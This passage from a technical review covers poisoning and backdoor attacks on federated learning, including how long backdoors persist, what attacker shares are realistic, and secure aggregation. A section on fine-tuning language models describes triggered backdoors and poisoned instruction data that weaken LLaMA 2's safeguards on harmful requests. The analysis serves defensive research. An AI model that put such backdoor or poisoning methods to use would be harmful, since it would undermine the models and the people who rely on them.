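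FedLAW may do worse than FedAvg because its ranking favours clients near the average. The alignment term is linear in a client's gradient, so a client that sends exactly the honest average gets the average honest alignment. Suppose alignment alone decided the ranking and honest clients were spread evenly around the average. With 80 attackers and 120 honest clients, 60 honest clients would rank above the attackers and 60 below. The server keeps 120 clients, so it would select the top 60 honest clients and 60 attackers. Attackers would make up half the selected clients, although they are 40% of all clients. The same calculation gives attackers 11%, 25% and 43% of the places when they are 10%, 20% and 30% of all clients.

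On CIFAR-10, FedLAW's deficit against FedAvg follows this pattern. It is almost zero with 10% attackers and largest with 30%, where the calculated increase in the attackers' share is also largest. The MNIST results fit less well, and Parsa and colleagues don't report detection counts for LIE, which would test the explanation directly.

### Attacks that stay consistent across rounds

A small bias does more damage if it points the same way in every round. In their work on multi-round consistency, Xie, Fang and Gong found that malicious clients in many poisoning attacks push in the same direction within a round but change direction from one round to the next, so later updates partly cancel earlier ones.

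Malicious updates can move a model much further if they point in the same direction every round. A hundred updates of length 1 in unrelated directions move it a distance of about 10, while a hundred in the same direction move it 100. Xie and colleagues found that attacks with a consistent direction did more damage than earlier attacks and got past a range of defences.

FLDetector treats consistent updates from a client across rounds as a sign of honesty, but client momentum makes a constant bias stand out. Momentum can also single out honest clients with unusual data.

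### After the attackers leave

A server may stop an attack and still have a damaged model. How long the damage lasts depends on whether honest training pushes against it. In 2021, Sun, Li and colleagues, in *FL-WBC*, gave a formula for this. Let $\delta_t$ be the difference between the parameters that training would have reached without the attack and the actual ones. Once the attackers have left, it changes approximately as

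$$\delta_t \approx \Big[\sum_k p_k \prod_i \big(I - \eta H_{k,i}\big)\Big]\,\delta_{t-1},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $H_{k,i}$ is the Hessian of client $k$'s loss at local step $i$, a matrix that describes how the loss curves in each direction.

Along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, each local step multiplies the damage by $1-\eta\lambda$. With a step size of $\eta = 0.01$ and 15 local steps per round, 4% of the damage is left after two rounds if $\lambda = 10$, while 86% is left after 100 rounds if $\lambda = 0.01$.

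Reversed updates move the model in directions that raise the honest clients' loss, so honest training counteracts them. An effective backdoor changes the model mostly along the flat directions described earlier, where honest training barely changes the parameters. Sun and colleagues' measurements support this account. When an attack was effective, multiplying its effect on the parameters by the honest clients' Hessians gave almost zero. They studied attackers who mislabel a few chosen inputs without a trigger, but the derivation does not depend on the attackers' goal, so it should also apply to backdoors.

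The formula suggests that a model recovers quickly from a brief inverse-gradient attack. It may not apply after a long one, because a model whose loss has diverged can be too far from a good solution for the approximation to hold. In that case, the server could detect the collapse in accuracy and restore a saved copy of the model. None of the experiments above stops an inverse-gradient attack partway and tracks the recovery, so the comparison relies on theory for these attacks.

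Lian and colleagues directly measured how backdoors persist by removing all malicious clients after the attack and training for another 100 rounds with only honest clients. They compared two attack schedules with the same expected number of malicious updates. In one, the server sampled the four attackers at random over 200 rounds. In the other, all four took part in each of 20 consecutive rounds. The table gives the success rate (%) of the full trigger under FedAvg, averaged over five runs.

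| Dataset and model | 200-round attack, at the end | 100 rounds later | 20-round attack, at the end | 100 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 92.0 | 67.3 | 95.8 | 30.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 97.8 | 96.1 | 99.8 | 85.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 94.4 | 79.3 | 98.5 | 43.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.0 | 53.2 | 92.0 | 32.0 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 81.1 | 60.8 | 87.6 | 35.1 |

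The short attack ends with a slightly higher success rate, but the long one leaves a much more durable backdoor. This may be because honest training continues throughout the long attack's 200 rounds and removes the parts of the backdoor that are easy to remove before the attack ends.

The effect on a backdoored model is much the same whether attackers leave or the server cuts their weight to zero, because either way they stop contributing. If FedLAW takes 20 rounds to exclude backdoor clients, the short attack is the closer comparison, though its attackers had their full FedAvg weight throughout. Even after that short attack, about a third of triggered CIFAR-10 images were still classified as the attacker intended 100 rounds later. A model may therefore still respond to the trigger after the attackers' weights reach zero.

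Neurotoxin, an attack from 2022, is designed to make backdoors last longer by concentrating them in parameters that honest training changes little, so that later honest updates are less likely to overwrite them. Lian and colleagues tested an adapted version with a single attacker and found no benefit. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, its success rate after 100 honest rounds was 3.8 points lower than a plain attacker's, but it had also started lower, and both attackers kept about a third of their initial success. Lian and colleagues caution that their adaptation may be weaker than the tuned original, because it estimates the direction of honest updates from the previous change in the shared model.

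Other attacks designed for persistence have higher reported success rates. Lian and colleagues cite one that still had a success rate of 79.5% on CIFAR-10 after 120 rounds with only honest clients, and another that had 86.7% after 100, though the second figure is the best of three runs. These attacks used different schedules and numbers of attackers, so the figures don't show which method lasts longest. Of the 19 studies of coordinated backdoors that Lian and colleagues reviewed, 12 don't measure persistence, since they report no results from a period with only honest clients.

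Robust aggregation can't remove a backdoor that is already in the model, because it only filters new updates. Sun and colleagues showed this with an attack in which five of the ten clients in the attack rounds were malicious. The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean did not block the attack, and its effect remained in later rounds when every client was honest.

Their remedy runs on the honest clients instead of the server. During local training, each honest client adds random noise to parameters where its loss appears nearly flat, which disrupts the parameter changes that would otherwise preserve the attack. This largely removed the attack's effect within one round when clients had similar data and within five when their data differed, with almost no loss of accuracy. The method depends on honest clients running the modified training. The noise might also erase rare but legitimate knowledge,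 such as how to recognise a disease that only one hospital sees, because most clients' losses are also nearly flat in the parameters that encode it.

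## Studies of realistic deployments

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker controls 10% to 40% of the clients and the server can see every update. Phone networks and hospital consortia differ from these simulations in ways that affect both the attacks and the server's ability to weight clients.

### How many clients an attacker can control

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* that the share of malicious clients usually assumed in studies is far too high for phones. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them. An attacker who wants to alter updates has to break into each device, or buy phones at about $25 each and unlock them, then evade malware scanners and keep up with changes to the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, put the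 realistic maximum at 0.01% of clients for attackers who alter updates and 0.1% for those who only poison data. These limits come from surveys and discussions among experts, and nobody has measured the real share.

The inverse-gradient attack falls under the stricter limit on how many clients an attacker can realistically control. A backdoor attacker who only poisons data could control ten times as many. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only attacks on overall accuracy, not backdoors. In their main attack, a close relative of the inverse-gradient attack, a compromised client trains to increase its loss and then rescales the update to get past the defence. With realistic shares of compromised clients, this attack reduced accuracy by at most about 1 percentage point under norm clipping, Multi-Krum and trimmed mean.

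The paper also concludes that plain averaging is robust, but that result depends on its measure of accuracy, which is the highest the model reached in any round. Against plain averaging, the attacker multiplies its update by a number as large as $10^{20}$, so a single malicious update ruins the model. The handwriting experiment has 34,000 clients and samples 50 per round. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, there are about three attackers, and they appear in roughly one round in 200. The recorded accuracy may therefore be that of the model before the first attacker was sampled. The paper also gives two different figures for the damage in this experiment, 10 points in its introduction and about 2 in its results.

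Sampling also protects less as the number of clients per round grows. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, a round of 100 clients has a 1% chance of including at least one attacker, while a round of 5,000, which Shejwalkar and colleagues give as the upper end for production systems, has a 39% chance.

In a small federation, even one attacker is a large share of the participants, such as 10% when one of ten hospitals is malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only poisoned data in this setting. They considered altered updates impractical because hospitals and banks sign contracts and maintain their software professionally. In a 16-participant network with no central server, Biswas and colleagues found that a single attacker's backdoor succeeded more than 60% of the time on average in the honest participants' models.

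Later work has questioned the low shares of malicious clients for phones too. Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed that service providers can keep out fake accounts. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* instead assumes one fake client for every five genuine ones, so the attacker doesn't need to compromise any genuine devices. How realistic this is depends on how hard it is to register a fake device. The share of malicious clients strongly affects the damage. With 10,000 clients and 1% sampled per round, *XFED* (2026) reports an attack impact of 22 under one defence when 5% of clients are malicious, and 73 when 20% are.

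These studies rely on simulations, and none documents an inverse-gradient or backdoor attack on a deployed federated learning system. The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because a backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy intact and a provider may not notice a mild loss of accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85%.

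### Random sampling and uneven devices

In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen and colleagues tested how attacks perform without several convenient assumptions.

| Common assumption | Their setting |
|---|---|
| Attackers take part on a fixed schedule | The server picks clients at random |
| 20% to 50% of clients are malicious | 1% to 10% are malicious |
| Attackers see honest clients' updates | Attackers see only one another's past updates |
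| Attackers scale up their updates | No scaling |
| Clients have similar data, equal devices and reliable connections | Label mixes differ, slower devices train less, and some uploads fail |
| Success in the final round is what counts | Average success and its variation over the last 10% of rounds |

The simulations used FedAvg with no defence and sampled ten of 100 clients each round. The six datasets cover images (CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST), text (news articles and film reviews) and tabular data (purchases and hospital records). Training lasted 2,000 rounds for the image datasets and 500 for the others.

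Several backdoors succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets under ideal conditions, but under practical conditions the results depended heavily on the dataset. On the hospital records, the edge-case attack still worked consistently, while the distributed backdoor, model replacement and Neurotoxin did much worse. On CIFAR-10 and both text datasets, several attacks kept a high success rate. Adding malicious clients didn't always help the attacks. On the purchase data, the distributed backdoor did well at one proportion of malicious clients, but main-task accuracy also collapsed, so the server would have detected the attack.

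These results show that backdoors remain possible with few, randomly sampled attackers, but they don't show how much random sampling weakens an attack. The two settings, as the paper defines them, differ in data, devices and connections, but attackers seem to be randomly sampled in both. The poor results for model replacement are also hard to interpret, because that attack works by scaling up the update, which the study's rules forbid, and the paper doesn't give the scaling factors it used.

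Random sampling is a weaker defence than Chen and colleagues' calculation suggests. They calculate that a given client has only a 0.001% chance of being selected for five consecutive rounds, but attackers don't need consecutive rounds to implant a backdoor. With ten attackers among 100 clients and ten places per round, an average of one attacker still takes part in each round. Lian and colleagues found that randomly sampled attackers left a more durable backdoor than attackers who all took part in 20 consecutive rounds.

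The study's software also includes two versions of the inverse-gradient attack. *SignFlip* flips the signs of a client's gradient updates, and *UpdateFlip* reverses its model update. Flipping every sign in a vector reverses it, so the two attacks can differ only if SignFlip acts during local training and UpdateFlip acts after it. Chen and colleagues publish no results for either because their results for attacks on overall accuracy were incomplete. The study therefore doesn't show whether realistic conditions weaken the inverse-gradient attack.

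It also leaves open how defences perform under these conditions. *Decoding FL Defenses*, a survey of 50 defence papers, reports that flawed experimental set-ups often create a false sense of security.

### Whether the server meets a client again

An aggregator can track a client's weight over time only if the client takes part repeatedly. Suppose a server randomly samples 100 of 100,000 phones in each of 1,000 rounds. Each phone is sampled once on average, but about 37% never take part, 37% take part once, and only 8% take part three or more times.

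The table compares this example with a hospital consortium and the simulations above.

| System | Clients | Sampled per round | Rounds | Average appearances per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital consortium (example) | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chen and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 | 25 |
| Phones (example) | 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 |
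| Shejwalkar and colleagues, FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 500 | 0.7 |

In the test with false losses, FedLAW needed about 22 weight updates to suppress reversing clients. A hospital would reach that number in 22 rounds, while a phone in the example would need about 22,000 rounds. Chen and colleagues say their study is about phones and similar devices, but each of their clients appears often enough for a server to build a record of it.

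Methods that score each round separately, such as FLTrust, can still reject a reversed update from a client that appears only once. A backdoor update is harder to recognise from a single round, so the lack of client history probably weakens defences against backdoors more. ARGUS ejects participants after repeated rejections, which is practical under Biswas and colleagues' assumption that attackers take part in every round. An attacker with many phones could use each one only once, so that none builds up a bad record.

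### When the server cannot see the updates

Updates can reveal private data, so some systems use *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client in the pair adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 5, 2 and −1:

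| Client | Update | Mask shared by A and B | Mask shared by A and C | Mask shared by B and C | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +10 | −4 | | 11 |
| B | 2 | −10 | | +7 | −1 |
| C | −1 | | +4 | −7 | −4 |
| Sum | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The server learns that the total is 6, but it can't work out the individual updates. Real systems use a separate mask for every parameter and do the arithmetic modulo a large number, so each masked value looks random. Clients also give one another encrypted shares of their secrets, which let the server remove the leftover masks if a phone drops out.

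Secure aggregation hides each client's update from the server by design (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems*), which protects attackers as well as honest clients. Krum, the median, FLTrust and FedLAW don't work with it, because they need to see individual updates. FedAvg does, because each client can multiply its update by its own data size before masking it.

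Seven of the 14 platforms in Chen and colleagues' survey list secure aggregation. Only two of these, IBM's platform and Flower, also list a robust aggregator, and offering both doesn't mean that the two features work together in the same training run.

Each client can attach a cryptographic proof that the length of its hidden update is within a set limit. The server can then reject scaled-up updates without seeing them. Inverse-gradient and backdoor updates within the limit still pass.

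The server can also divide clients into small groups, use secure aggregation within each group, and apply a robust rule to the group averages. Larger groups give more privacy but less robustness. With 10% malicious clients and groups of ten, about 65% of groups contain at least one attacker. If the honest clients agree, a group with one client that reverses its gradient still moves the model in the right direction, at 80% of the normal speed. In a backdoor attack, however, all the groups with an attacker would contain a diluted backdoor, so the median of the groups would no longer have a clean majority. The server would also see weights only for groups, so it could identify a persistent attacker only by reshuffling the groups over many rounds and checking which client keeps appearing in suspicious groups.

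A more general solution is to run the robust aggregation rule on encrypted updates, on several servers that don't share their data with each other, or inside protected hardware. This preserves the client weights but adds a lot of computation. Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, so 5,000 clients require about 12.5 million comparisons of full-length vectors per round, even before encryption.

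### Clean data and extra messages

Some scoring rules need more than the clients' updates. FedLAW adds a second exchange to each round, which is manageable for hospitals but harder with phones because they often disconnect. If 10% of phones drop out during each exchange, 81% complete both. FLTrust needs a clean dataset on the server, which Dao and colleagues call unrealistic because it conflicts with the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide. However, a company could collect a hundred examples from volunteers or its own staff.

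In recent results, aggregators that use data held on the server withstood reversed gradients much better than those that don't. *FedReason* (2026) describes an aggregator in which a large language model inspects statistics about the clients' updates and sets their weights, with the help of a test set on the server. In a sign-flipping attack by three of ten clients, FedReason reached 85.24% accuracy and FLTrust 85.95%, compared with about 87.8% without an attack. The median, trimmed mean and Krum, which use no server data, reached only 51% to 57%.

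In both runs, FedReason excluded all three sign-flipping clients starting in round 1 and excluded no honest clients. On average, the attackers held 0.43% of the total weight. This is another case of reversing clients losing their influence almost immediately, but the attack was easier to detect than a plain reversal. In one of the runs, the malicious updates were about three times as long as the median update. If the seven honest clients all send the same update $g$, three attackers sending $-3g$ turn the average of the ten updates into $-0.2g$, which would explain why FedAvg fell to chance level. Plain reversals would have left the average at $0.4g$.

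### Fine-tuning language models

Companies and hospitals can also use federated learning to adapt an existing language model to their own text. Most experiments with this approach use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters, so clients send only those. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained about 16.8 million parameters this way for LLaMA 2, a model with nearly 7 billion.

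The experiments used ten clients, up to four of them malicious, and all ten took part in each of the 20 rounds. In one test, the backdoor made LLaMA 2 respond with negative sentiment when a prompt contained the trigger. The table gives results for five ways of building the trigger. FreqFed is a defence that looks for unusual frequency patterns in updates.

| Aggregator | Backdoor success, lowest to highest (%) | Malicious updates caught, average (%) | Honest updates rejected, average (%) |
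|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 44.2–92.0 | – | – |
| RFA | 47.1–91.0 | – | – |
| FLAME | 49.0–88.0 | 19.0 | 49.5 |
| FreqFed | 53.1–94.2 | 23.3 | 51.7 |
| FedGraph | 0.0 | 95.5 | 2.3 |

(The paper gives FLAME's average as 15.94% caught, but the five results it lists average 19.0%.)

FLAME did worse than random exclusion would have. With four attackers among ten clients, it kept an average of 3.2 malicious and 3.0 honest updates per round, so more than half of the updates it accepted were malicious.

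FedGraph, the new defence, links clients whose updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8. It then describes each client by its position in the resulting network and gives outliers zero weight. Like FoolsGold, it relies on attackers' updates resembling one another more than honest updates do. Detection was harder with very uneven data, where FedGraph caught only 56% of malicious updates for one type of trigger and rejected 15% of honest ones.

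The quality of the trained models is a reason for caution. Chen, Xu and colleagues report a *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of about 256,000 under FedAvg and 353 under FedGraph. LLaMA 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so uniform guessing would give a perplexity of 32,000. If the FedAvg figure is for that model, its ordinary performance had collapsed, and the attack was hardly a stealthy backdoor. In another test, attacks meant to make LLaMA 2 answer harmful requests succeeded under FedAvg 43% to 57% of the time with the trigger and 40% to 47% without it. The trigger made little difference, so the attack mostly weakened the model's safeguards in general.

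Honest clients can also introduce a backdoor by unknowingly training on poisoned text from public sources. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) studied this in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, using ten clients with similar data, 100 rounds and two models of about 7 billion parameters. When poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data and were spread across all clients, the backdoor succeeded 93% to nearly 100% of the time. With 2% poisoned, it still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

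They also measured how strong the backdoor was in each round's combined update $\Delta$. They estimated the backdoor's direction $v$ as the difference between the average updates of affected and clean clients, scaled to length 1, and computed

$$\frac{\langle \Delta, v\rangle^2}{\|\Delta - \langle \Delta, v\rangle v\|^2}.$$

For example, if $\Delta = (1, 0.5)$ and the backdoor lies along the second coordinate, the ratio is 0.25. In the experiments, the ratio rose quickly to a peak, then declined slowly.

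The decline supports the earlier prediction that backdoor clients with a fixed target become harder to detect as the attack succeeds. A server that starts checking late may find nothing unusual, and one that lets clients' weights recover may restore an attacker's influence. The server can't compute this ratio itself because it doesn't know which clients are affected.

As long as fewer than half the clients had poisoned data, Krum and FreqFed kept the backdoor's success close to zero. Every defence failed when more than half did. FreqFed failed in Chen, Xu and colleagues' experiments, although only four of ten clients were malicious. In those experiments, the clients had less similar data and the attackers enlarged their updates by 20%, but neither study tested whether these differences explain FreqFed's different results.

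Both language-model studies concern backdoors. For reversed updates, *TinyGuard* (2026) tested sign-flipping on LoRA parameters with 20% malicious clients and reports that its defence still worked, but the model classified images. LoRA also makes reversal less exact. It adds a product of two matrices, $BA$, to the frozen weights. If honest training changes them by $\delta B$ and $\delta A$, the product changes by

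$$\delta B\,A + B\,\delta A + \delta B\,\delta A.$$

When an attacker reverses both changes, the first two terms change sign but the last one doesn't. The last term is negligible for small updates, so the attack works as usual. After long local training, that term may matter more, and reversing what the client sends no longer exactly reverses its effect on the model.
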